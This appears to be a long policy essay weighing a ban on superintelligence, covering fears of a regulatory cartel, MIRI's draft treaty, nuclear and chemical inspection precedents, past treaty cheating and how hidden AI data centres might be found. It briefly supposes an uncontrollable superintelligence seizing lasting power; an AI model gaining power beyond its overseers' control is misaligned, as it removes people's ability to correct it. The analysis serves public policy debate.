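Ball began with the difficulty of defining superintelligence in a statute. He expects that in practice a ban would allow the next generation of models and forbid the one after that. Someone would then have to find out whether the forbidden generation was safe, which he thinks would require building at least large parts of the system and testing it in a confined setting. Under the ban, only a specially approved group could do that work. "At that point you have a monopoly," he said, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind".

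Ban advocates partly accept his premise about testing. Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker models, and MIRI's treaty would permit some supervised training. But Scher and colleagues write that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in very capable systems, when humanity could no longer recover from a failure. If so, experiments on weaker models could never fully settle whether superintelligence was safe, and a developer would eventually have to build something close to the banned technology.

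The rest of Ball's argument applies mainly to how a ban ends, because no approved group would be building superintelligence while the ban lasted. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies campaign stresses that it wants treaties to bind governments as well as companies, and that it isn't asking states to take over the work. But the MIRI team suggests that one condition for lifting its restrictions could be a globally monitored development project. If that were the only project allowed to proceed, it would be very close to the cartel Ball describes.

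Ball has drawn this distinction himself. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, collected early reactions to it, including Ball's. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said that humanity should never build superintelligence. He was concerned by the condition that the ban would last until developers had shown superintelligence to be safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who supposed the drafters had added the condition as a compromise to attract people like Ball. A permanent ban avoids the approved monopoly, but it also gives up for good the benefits that Ball hopes for.

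Tegmark argued in the debate that safety rules needn't create a monopoly. He wants an "FDA for AI", named after the US agency that approves medicines. A company would have to convince independent experts with no money at stake that its system's benefits outweighed its harms. For a very powerful system, it would also have to show that it could keep the system under control. The regulator would not build anything, and any company that met the standard could go ahead. Tegmark compared this with nuclear power, where, he said, a company must calculate a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before it can start construction.

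Tegmark's example from medicine was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies, which is wrong. There were roughly 10,000 victims, most of them born in other countries because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug for sale in the United States. This history supports his case for requiring approval before release better than his version did.

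Ball replied that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, not a ban. He added that aviation regulators check whether engines, alloys and company procedures meet specific standards, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash, and that nobody has comparable standards for a system that can do almost anything. A regulator of such a general technology would need very broad authority, and he expects politicians to broaden it further, for instance by requiring that a model not cause job losses. Established businesses could then use the regulator as "a cudgel to prevent technological change". That too would concentrate power, in the hands of whoever could block a new product.

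Carlsmith largely agrees with Tegmark about enforcement within one country. The American aviation regulator certifies planes without making any, and plane makers still compete. He thinks this separation between regulating and building would be much harder to maintain between rival countries, which have no neutral referee. An American developer seeking approval would have to give its most valuable methods to an international body. If some of the body's staff came from China, or might be secretly working for China, American officials would assume the secrets had leaked, perhaps into a hidden Chinese project. Governments might respond by sharing everything in one joint programme or by letting the strongest country enforce the rules alone. Either choice would move the world towards the monopoly Ball fears. A ban that stopped every developer would avoid this problem until one asked to resume.

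Some of the disagreement is about how likely disaster is. When the host asked for his estimate, Ball put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot because he doesn't take the question seriously. Nathan Labenz, who rebroadcast the debate on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, as *Superintelligence*, can't get his own estimate below 1 per cent and signed the Statement. But he dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI, and he thinks advocates' reliance on that comparison supports Ball's view that turning the Statement into good policy will be hard. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 per cent, a global cartel could easily be the larger danger, but at the 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues use, many people would accept some risk of abuse to prevent catastrophe.

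### Powers that outlast the emergency

Governments often keep powers they acquired in a crisis. The economist Robert Higgs called this a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the US government. He found that the state grew during wars and depressions, then shrank only part of the way back. American employers, for example, began withholding income tax from most workers' wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and they still do. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it.

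Governments do sometimes give up emergency powers. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939, and officials soon used them for purposes unrelated to the war. In December 1950 a driver called Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the government for still relying on a wartime law, and ministers abolished the cards in 1952. It helped that the war had plainly ended. A ban on superintelligence might have no such clear end, and officials whose jobs depended on the ban would be advising on whether the danger had passed.

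Governments can also stretch the powers they already have. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to ban Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Prakash Narayanan, co-host of an AI programme, called the move "a little bit of a small tyranny" and said such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed the precedent even though he thought officials had acted clumsily and from bad motives. The episode suggests that giving officials more discretion is risky, but also that AI can be subject to arbitrary power without a ban on superintelligence. A law that spelled out the grounds for intervention and allowed appeals could be less arbitrary than the action against Fable.

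Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that constant warnings of catastrophe could lead to a totalitarian world state. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he accepted that nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI could be existential dangers, but said people should be equally afraid of such a state, because world government is the usual political answer to all three. In his religious terms, the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Douthat pointed out that a world state would have uses for the surveillance technology Thiel has invested in.

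Thiel's warning describes how a would-be tyrant could exploit fear, but it applies equally to a ban on a harmless technology and a ban on one that would kill everybody, so it doesn't help to tell a false alarm from a true one. A treaty between sovereign states is also very different from a world state, though how different depends on who controls the treaty.

### A council of two

MIRI's draft would give most of the power to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The council could admit other countries with significant power or influence over AI development. Scher and colleagues want few members because a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect the two governments to bring nearly all other countries into the agreement through diplomatic influence, security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, economic sanctions.

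The United States and China would restrain each other. Neither could easily turn the council against the other, and each would have inspectors in the other's data centres. An American president who wanted to use the country's chips to secretly train a system for domestic control would have to do it in front of Chinese inspectors, and a Chinese leader would face the same problem.

Other countries would have much less protection. Brazil, for example, would have to open its data centres and restrict its researchers under rules that two foreign governments could change. If those two agreed, Brazil would have little practical means of appeal. Even the widely criticised UN Security Council spreads power more broadly, with five permanent members that hold vetoes and ten other members elected for two-year terms.

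Intelligence agencies would do much of the searching for hidden chips, and they rarely show their evidence to the people they accuse. This secrecy would matter most when the coalition decided to act. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but countries could escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project, a phrase that could cover many kinds of action. Carlsmith discusses cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, and suggests that countries could deliberately build approved data centres in places where others could attack them if the agreement collapsed.

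The United States and Britain justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by claiming that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Less than two weeks before the war, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors were right, but the invasion went ahead. International inspectors can't stop a powerful country from acting on a false accusation, even if they publicly contradict it. Under MIRI's treaty, the countries most able to act on a false accusation would also run the council.

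Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They say governments could abuse its centralised AI infrastructure, its monitoring of training runs and its tracking of researchers. The agreement would also leave existing AI systems in use, including any that governments already use to monitor their citizens. Since almost all large clusters would be in declared facilities, a government that wanted to seize its country's computing power would know where to find it.

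### What nuclear and chemical inspectors may do

Supporters of a ban reply that states already have this kind of power. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies campaign says that restricting one research programme would matter a great deal to the AI industry but be "a drop in the bucket" for governments, which already regulate countless activities and have banned chemical weapons. It adds that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. That is true, but nuclear and chemical inspectors have narrower powers than those MIRI proposes.

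The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Under the standard agreement, its inspectors mostly visit places the country has declared. They count and weigh material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi programme, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol, which more than 140 countries have brought into force. It lets inspectors visit more places, including uranium mines and some research sites, usually with 24 hours' notice. The country can shield commercial secrets during a visit and can reject individual inspectors. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises don't have to accept full inspections. The agency has no police, and when it demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused.

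The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has greater powers on paper. Its inspectors routinely visit declared weapons sites and commercial chemical plants. Any member country can also demand a challenge inspection of any location in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The inspected country has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them inside the requested perimeter, and it can cover sensitive equipment. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. American law requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry, and it lets the president turn down an inspection that might threaten national security.

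| | IAEA | OPCW | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections | Declared nuclear material and sites | Declared weapons sites and chemical plants | Declared AI facilities |
| Other places | More places under the Additional Protocol | Any location, at another member's request | Suspected sites, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Speed | Usually 24 hours' notice | Access within 108 hours of arrival | Access about 12 hours after landing |
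| Individual experts | No general monitoring | Interviews with staff at inspected sites | Interviews and monitoring of employment |
| Most powerful countries | Largely exempt | Covered | Covered, but they lead the council |

These inspectorates are good evidence that the part of the AI treaty that resembles them would not concentrate power dangerously. Hundreds of foreign officials enter sensitive industrial sites every year, and this has not turned the countries they visit into tyrannies. Inspecting large data centres would be similar, and the AI treaty would be fairer than the nuclear one in that it would cover the great powers. But nuclear and chemical inspectors visit a limited number of sites, give countries time to prepare, and don't track scientists' careers. Their record is therefore weak evidence on whether a system with faster access, routine help from intelligence agencies and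 controls on research would be equally harmless. The nuclear and chemical treaties may have been safe for civil liberties partly because they gave inspectors so little power.

### Power without a ban

Another reply is that uncontrolled development would concentrate power far more. Scher and colleagues expect that without an agreement, a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, will build superintelligence with little public oversight. If it worked as intended, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They could gain an unmatched economic and military advantage and might never have to give it up. A ban would at least allow time to create institutions that could control such a system.

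This comparison assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which MIRI considers unlikely with anything like present methods. If nobody could, the system would gain lasting power instead of its builders. The argument is therefore mainly for people who are more optimistic than MIRI about alignment. It also assumes that one developer would get far ahead of the others. If several companies stayed roughly level, they might keep one another in check, although that would do little against a government that took them all over.

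*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues that regulation could itself concentrate power. If only a few groups are allowed to have advanced models, it argues, power will go to those with the resources to train them and those ruthless enough to steal them, and these groups could become more powerful than any state. The essay recommends that developers share their models openly so that no group gets far ahead.

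The objection that enforcement would concentrate power dangerously is strong against licensing, which lets a few approved companies continue, so it would apply to the American bill's licensing stage. It is weaker against a ban that also binds governments and leading companies, because then nobody would have the more powerful model. Sharing models openly would spread power at first, but it would make a later ban much harder to enforce.

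Carlsmith thinks power could become dangerously concentrated whether or not AI is restrained, and he doesn't decide which danger is greater. Concentration of power is his most salient worry about restraint, particularly if one country or coalition used AI-powered military dominance to impose the rules. He would worry even if that coalition were democratic. Democratic countries could also give up a lead over authoritarian ones. But unrestrained AI could concentrate power in companies or governments, and a slower pace would give societies more time to adapt their checks and balances. He warns people who support restraint for the sake of alignment not to assume that it helps equally with concentration of power. He still concludes that restraint is worth serious effort, and he is more confident about rules within countries than between them.

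### Limits on the enforcers

Scher and colleagues propose narrow powers, transparency and multinational control, and Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and setting expiry dates. Each of these limits would make abuse harder, but most would also help anyone trying to evade the ban.

A narrow remit would limit officials to overseeing large-scale AI development. The law could forbid them to use inspection records for tax, immigration or ordinary criminal cases, and make misuse a crime. Officials could also cite the remit to refuse the extra tasks, such as protecting jobs, that Ball expects politicians to add. But inspectors might have to ignore anything the drafters failed to foresee. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly checked declared material at Iraq's main nuclear centre while secret work went on in other buildings there. If researchers found a way to build dangerous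 AI without large clusters, a body that could only examine large clusters would have to wait for governments to amend the treaty before it could investigate.

Privacy-preserving checks would let inspectors learn whether a site was obeying the rules without learning much else. A power meter, for example, can show that a site is training a model without exposing anyone's data. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a similar idea for nuclear warheads from 1996 to 2002, using equipment that would display only pass or fail so that inspectors couldn't learn the weapon's design. But every party has to trust such equipment, and each will suspect the others of tampering with it. A yes-or-no result will also leave out things that an experienced inspector might notice, such as a locked room that isn't on the plans.

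Courts could require a warrant before officials searched a home or office, and could hear appeals from researchers, companies and countries facing sanctions. But even a three-day hearing would miss the 12-hour target for reaching a cluster and give the operator time to delete files. Judges could allow emergency searches and review them afterwards, but officials might then describe most searches as emergencies. Secret evidence causes another problem. From 2006 an American court that sits in secret, and normally hears only the government's side, repeatedly approved the collection of records of millions of Americans' phone calls. An ordinary appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, but it could do so only because a leak had made the programme public. An open court would protect people better but could reveal how agencies find hidden projects.

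Adding members to the council would make it harder for the United States and China to act in their own interests, but each added government could delay a decision, protect an ally or leak the date of an inspection. An independent body could also check the evidence before anyone imposed sanctions or used force. Publishing the reasons for each decision would expose bias, but it would also show evaders which methods had worked.

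An expiry date gives legislators an opportunity to end a power, but they may not take it. When Congress expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress kept an expiry date on the power used for the phone records programme, extended that power several times, and let it lapse in 2020.

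The effect of an expiry date on a ban would depend largely on what happened if governments failed to agree on renewal. If the ban lapsed unless every council member renewed it, the United States or China could end it by refusing. Companies would have a reason to keep chips and researchers ready for the ban to lapse, and a country planning to race could wait until then. If the ban instead continued until the members voted to end it, the date would do little more than schedule a review. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

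A regular review would also need a standard for deciding when to end the ban. Carlsmith suggests comparing the benefit of another year's delay with its harm. He assumes that humanity faces a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, delay is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the danger from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. This standard would let a ban end before scientists fully agreed, which would make it less likely to become permanent. But nobody can measure the yearly reduction in danger, so officials who wanted to keep their powers could always claim that it was large enough, and a government eager to resume development could claim that it had fallen to zero.

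## Could a state run a secret programme anyway?

A government that signs a ban still controls its own military bases, intelligence agencies and secrecy laws, and critics say it would have a strong reason to use them to hide a programme. If every other country had stopped, a country that secretly built a superintelligence it could control could gain a military and economic lead that nobody could reverse. The incentive to cheat therefore grows as other countries' compliance improves. Even a country that would rather stop might start a hidden project because it fears that others will do the same.

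Some official US advisers already want a lead in advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI at least as capable as humans at every mental task. The commission was proposing an open race without a treaty, so its recommendation doesn't show that the United States would break a ban it had signed.

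Advocates of a ban answer that no government would cheat if it understood the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. It suggests that people who expect cheating are imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But such a leader would not be unusual, because many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues. The argument therefore applies best to governments much more pessimistic than those experts, and a treaty would also have to hold among governments that aren't.

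### If the military is exempt

A government could develop superintelligence without breaking the ban if the ban exempted its armed forces. The European Union's AI Act has such an exemption for AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement also lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors.

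A ban with a similar exemption could move frontier development from companies into classified programmes, where the same engineers could keep working on the same chips under a defence contract. In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts with the same limit to Anthropic, Google and xAI, so it already works with all four companies. Independent researchers could no longer test the most capable models, and reporters and legislators would hear less about accidents. Some critics think that if only private companies paused, defence projects would become the most advanced within about three years, though that figure is a guess and depends on the armed forces getting enough chips. Any further halt would then need a treaty covering secret military research.

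A classified programme can still have safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government-led project be required to report to its overseers at set intervals and whenever it scales up its compute or finds worrying capabilities. It also proposes formal ways for staff to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Those rules could work in a lawful secret programme, but the leaders of one that violated a treaty would have a strong reason to silence dissent, because a single complaint to the wrong person could expose it.

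MIRI's draft avoids the exemption by binding governments too, but inspectors then have to enter military sites. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two countries can both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who inspects such sites. The United States and the Soviet Union settled this question in a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Under it, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. But they mainly checked what left the gates. An inspector inside a military data centre might learn what the computers were working on, unless inspectors could do most of the checking with a power meter or similar device.

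### Bostrom's list

Nick Bostrom discusses both secret programmes and military exemptions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Most of the paper asks when superintelligence should arrive if the only aim is to benefit people who are already alive. It weighs the years of life that superintelligence might add against the chance that it kills everyone. Near the end, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They fall into four groups:

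- **Campaigning for a pause.** If no catastrophe follows, people who warned of one lose credibility. The campaign might also sharpen rivalry between countries, push some activists into extremism, or lead companies and officials to close ranks against safety researchers.
- **Poor timing or design.** A pause might come too early and look pointless, add paperwork without reducing risk, or harden into a permanent ban.
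- **Side effects.** A pause might cause a recession, prolong dangers that better AI could have reduced, create a powerful apparatus of control, or end in a sudden jump in capability.
- **Evasion.** Work might go underground or to less careful developers, or move into the military under an exemption. Parties to a treaty might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

Bostrom thinks an international ban could avoid some of the dangers of militarisation if it covered all frontier development and governments could verify it. But he thinks such a ban would be more likely to become permanent, and that enforcing it might lead towards totalitarian government. Without tight enforcement, he expects work to continue in uncooperative countries and in covert programmes run by countries that had signed.

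Supporters of a pause object that much of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail, which doesn't show that racing ahead is safer. They add that AI companies are already resisting regulation, and that a pause in 2026 is much less likely to be premature than one in 2023 would have been. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his list can't settle whether a pause would do more harm than good. But legislators can't guarantee that a ban will succeed, so the comparison should include the likely harm if it fails.

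Another reply is that driving research underground would help, because scientists in hiding can't publish. Each team would have to make every breakthrough for itself, which would slow the whole field. This is persuasive for small groups, but a government programme could employ thousands of people, let them share results with one another, and steal its rivals' findings.

Readers also worried about how others would use Bostrom's paper. One critic expected people to quote its memorable phrases as advice to speed up development. Bostrom replied that he had examined only one ethical standpoint, which he would not endorse as the whole truth. He wrote in the paper that the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

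### What earlier treaties missed

Critics of a pause have long cited Soviet cheating. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* mentions that the Soviet Union ignored the treaty banning biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them. The history supports the critics more strongly than this brief mention suggests.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty documents. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business while developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. By most estimates, the wider programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, which American officials doubted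 but couldn't disprove. The West got its first detailed account of the programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme for about nine years. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors count its declared material. After Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981, Iraq began secretly enriching uranium, with thousands of staff and a budget that probably ran to billions of dollars. Part of the programme used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had largely abandoned after the 1940s. Western analysts had been watching for more modern equipment. When the Gulf War started in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later identified more than 20. They succeeded because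 Iraq had lost a war, the UN Security Council had given them unusual powers, and a defector told them what to look for.

Other governments have caught some programmes much earlier. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, informed the CIA for years. In January 1988 the agency brought him to the United States, and American officials then made Taiwan, which had not built a bomb, close a reactor that could have supplied plutonium. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Construction had begun by 2007, and intelligence agencies discovered the plant before any centrifuges were running.

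Discovery stopped the secret nuclear programme of Taiwan, which depended on American protection, but it did not stop Iran's. Iran's Fordow plant began enriching uranium about two years after it was exposed. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty. Fordow was one of the targets of that strike, almost 16 years after its exposure.

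The biological treaty was much easier to break than the nuclear one because it had no inspectors and no organisation to employ them. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Biological weapons programmes are also easier to hide. A fermenter can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a small stock can quickly grow into a large one. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either requires big specialised plants, and inspectors can weigh the material.

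An AI treaty would resemble the nuclear treaty as long as dangerous systems need many advanced chips, which only a few factories make. It would become more like the biological weapons treaty if better methods let a laboratory build those systems with ordinary equipment. Iraq's programme also shows that inspectors have to search for what a country hasn't declared as well as count what it has, and consider methods that the leading countries don't use.

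### Signs of a hidden data centre

A state could disguise a secret programme's work inside a declared data centre, or run the programme at a site that inspectors didn't know about. In a declared data centre, it would have to contend with power meters, cameras and inspectors' visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking these buildings for hidden rooms. To find an undeclared site, intelligence agencies would need to notice some trace of its chips, construction, power use, heat or staff.

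The manufacture and sale of chips leave records, but the records have large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million could probably be traced too, leaving perhaps a million with unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote the paper, treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million chips is about 15 times the 64,000 needed for the 90-day run described earlier. These chips are probably spread among many owners, but records alone can't rule out that a state has collected a large share of them.

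Smuggling figures are even less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the difference is enough for about 20 clusters of 64,000 chips. Under a treaty, China would have to declare these chips, but other governments would have no accurate total to check its declaration against.

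Building a secret data centre requires generators, transformers and cooling equipment from a limited number of suppliers, whose orders could reveal the project. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, delivery times for Chinese-made parts will lengthen without explanation if China starts diverting them to its own secret sites. Longer delivery times would be weak evidence by themselves, since ordinary demand for data centres also causes them.

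Large sites are the easiest to detect from their heat and electricity use. The estimates below come from *How to Catch a GPU*, except the power figure for the largest site, which comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | How the site looks from outside if nobody disguises it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 megawatts | A very large cooling plant and power supply |
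| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too big for the building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one in his sample above ten megawatts and missed all four below that. Nobody had tried to hide these buildings, so the result is weak evidence about whether the program would find a site that a state was hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. They caution that the 10,000-chip threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better than published research suggests.

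Electricity records are of limited help in finding a secret data centre. Several hundred data centres worldwide draw more than ten megawatts, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A military could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that naval reactors already produce as much as a large cluster would need, and that signs of underground building don't reveal what the space is for. Even a fully mapped data centre can have unknown users, because agreements to rent computing power are sometimes secret, according to Epoch AI researchers quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

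People may therefore be the best source of evidence, as they were in Taiwan and the Soviet Union. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that intelligence agencies start with the individuals and organisations likely to take part in banned work, much as they did when looking for secret weapons programmes in the past. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Harry Truman, as vice-president, didn't know what it was making. Soviet intelligence knew, because some of the project's scientists were passing on secrets. It is harder to hide a project from a rival state's spies than from the public. Yet Biopreparat also employed thousands of people, and no senior insider defected to the West for about 15 years. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred experts, and fewer still if AI systems did much of the research.

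### Breakout time and detection time

Arms controllers use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to build a weapon once it decided to cheat. Detection is useful only if it comes early enough for others to respond before that time is up. The IAEA therefore aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, and of uranium that still needs enriching within a year. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

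Nobody can calculate a breakout time for superintelligence, because nobody knows how much compute it needs. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to train a model under three assumptions, with each chip performing 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Hidden H100s | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 years | 16 years | 160 years |
| 100,000 | 2 months | 1.6 years | 16 years |
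| 500,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3.2 years |

The state would also have to build the site. In 2024 xAI set up 100,000 chips in an existing factory in Memphis in 122 days, working openly and with normal suppliers. Even if a secret project matched that speed, it would need about six months from the start of construction to finish the smallest run in the table, and almost two years to finish the middle one. Experiments would add to both times, since developers usually need many smaller runs before they know how to do the big one. A project that had stolen a leading model could skip some of that work. According to the report that TIME describes, neither AI companies nor their data centres could stop a determined state from stealing one.

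No published study estimates how quickly intelligence agencies would find such a site, and *How to Catch a GPU* gives sizes but not detection times. If agencies had a 5 per cent chance of finding the site each month, the project would have about a 74 per cent chance of staying hidden for six months and a 31 per cent chance for 23 months. If the monthly chance were 10 per cent, those figures would fall to 53 and 9 per cent. The real monthly chance would vary, rising while chips and equipment were being moved and perhaps falling once the site was running quietly. But small improvements in detection matter much more if the project needs years than if it needs months.

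In past cases, agencies took years to find even the secret programmes they caught early, and a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a large training run in much less time. But those agencies had no worldwide register of the key component, whereas an AI treaty would provide one for chips. Iraq's long nuclear programme also failed to produce a bomb, and a secret AI project could spend years without reaching superintelligence.

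The AI Futures Project has modelled a secret programme in more detail than most. Its *AI 2040* sets out a plan in which China and the United States delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch, a covert project has computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million by 2029 and uses around half of them for AI research, so the covert project has about 0.5% of the computing power of open research. The team expects the project to progress slowly and thinks other countries would very likely discover it. By 2040, the team expects better lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks to make everyone very confident that no such project exists, though today's lie detectors are not reliable enough for that. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team calls its modelling a best guess, says members had different intuitions, and reports "substantial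 uncertainty".

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with declared ones. That argument holds only if declared projects continue, as the plan allows for several years before its pause. Under a ban that stopped everyone at once, a hidden project with half of one per cent of the chips could be the only one advancing. One supporter of dismantling the chip industry still guesses that espionage would expose a project with 100,000 hidden chips more than 70 per cent of the time. He reasons that governments willing to destroy their own chip-making machines would search very hard, and that the hidden chips would mostly wear out after about five years.

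### How much cheating a ban could tolerate

If Anyone Builds It says governments should make cheating on a treaty "difficult and costly", with military force as a last resort. Advocates don't claim that a treaty would make cheating impossible. On this view, a ban succeeds if it deters governments from cheating or keeps those that do cheat from moving fast enough to finish.

As a rough rule, cheating looks worthwhile only if (1 − q) × s × G is greater than q × L, where q is the chance that others catch the project in time, s is the chance that an uncaught project succeeds, G is the gain from success and L is the loss if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 70 per cent and an uncaught project has a one in five chance of success, the gain has to be about 12 times the loss. Sanctions, military strikes and the fear of losing control of the system all make a ratio that high less likely. But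 a leader who expects permanent supremacy may think the gain is hundreds of times the loss, and one who expects rivals to cheat may see staying out as the greater risk.

Critics reply that a ban on superintelligence would have to fail less often than other treaties have. The Soviet biological programme was a huge violation, but it didn't give Moscow control of the world, and other countries could still respond after learning of it. If a hidden project built an uncontrollable superintelligence, there might be nobody left to respond.

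When governments keep trying, high detection rates offer less protection than they seem to. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models secret nuclear programmes using a detection probability of about 90 per cent, the IAEA's target for large diversions of material. That is probably generous for hidden sites, since the target concerns material that inspectors already monitor. If a country started a secret AI project every five years for 30 years, and others had a 90 per cent chance of catching each one, they would have a 47 per cent chance of missing at least one of the six. If only one in five missed projects could reach superintelligence, the chance of a disaster or a decisive lead over the 30 years would be about 11 per cent. Critics can fairly call that too high, but advocates can answer that it is no worse than the danger many experts see in having no ban,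 and that the delay gives researchers 30 years to reduce the danger.

Much more efficient algorithms would make a secret programme easier to hide. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant proposed permanently stationing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories to restrict what researchers could publish. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any method that made superintelligence possible on a few chips. Each could secretly run it at a site too small for anyone to find. The agreement would then hold only if both governments feared the result enough not to run the method even when they were sure they wouldn't be caught.

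## Would the work move to more reckless developers?

Even if every government that signed a ban kept its word, developers outside the ban could carry on. The ban would stop developers who respect safety laws, and the work could then pass to foreign rivals, companies in countries with lax rules, or criminals, who would probably take less care. Critics conclude that a ban might leave fewer projects trying to build superintelligence but make the first to succeed more dangerous.

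Some supporters of a ban partly accept this selection argument. MIRI wrote in November 2025 that if only some countries join a treaty, cautious developers slow down "while the reckless race ahead", and extinction or war becomes more likely.

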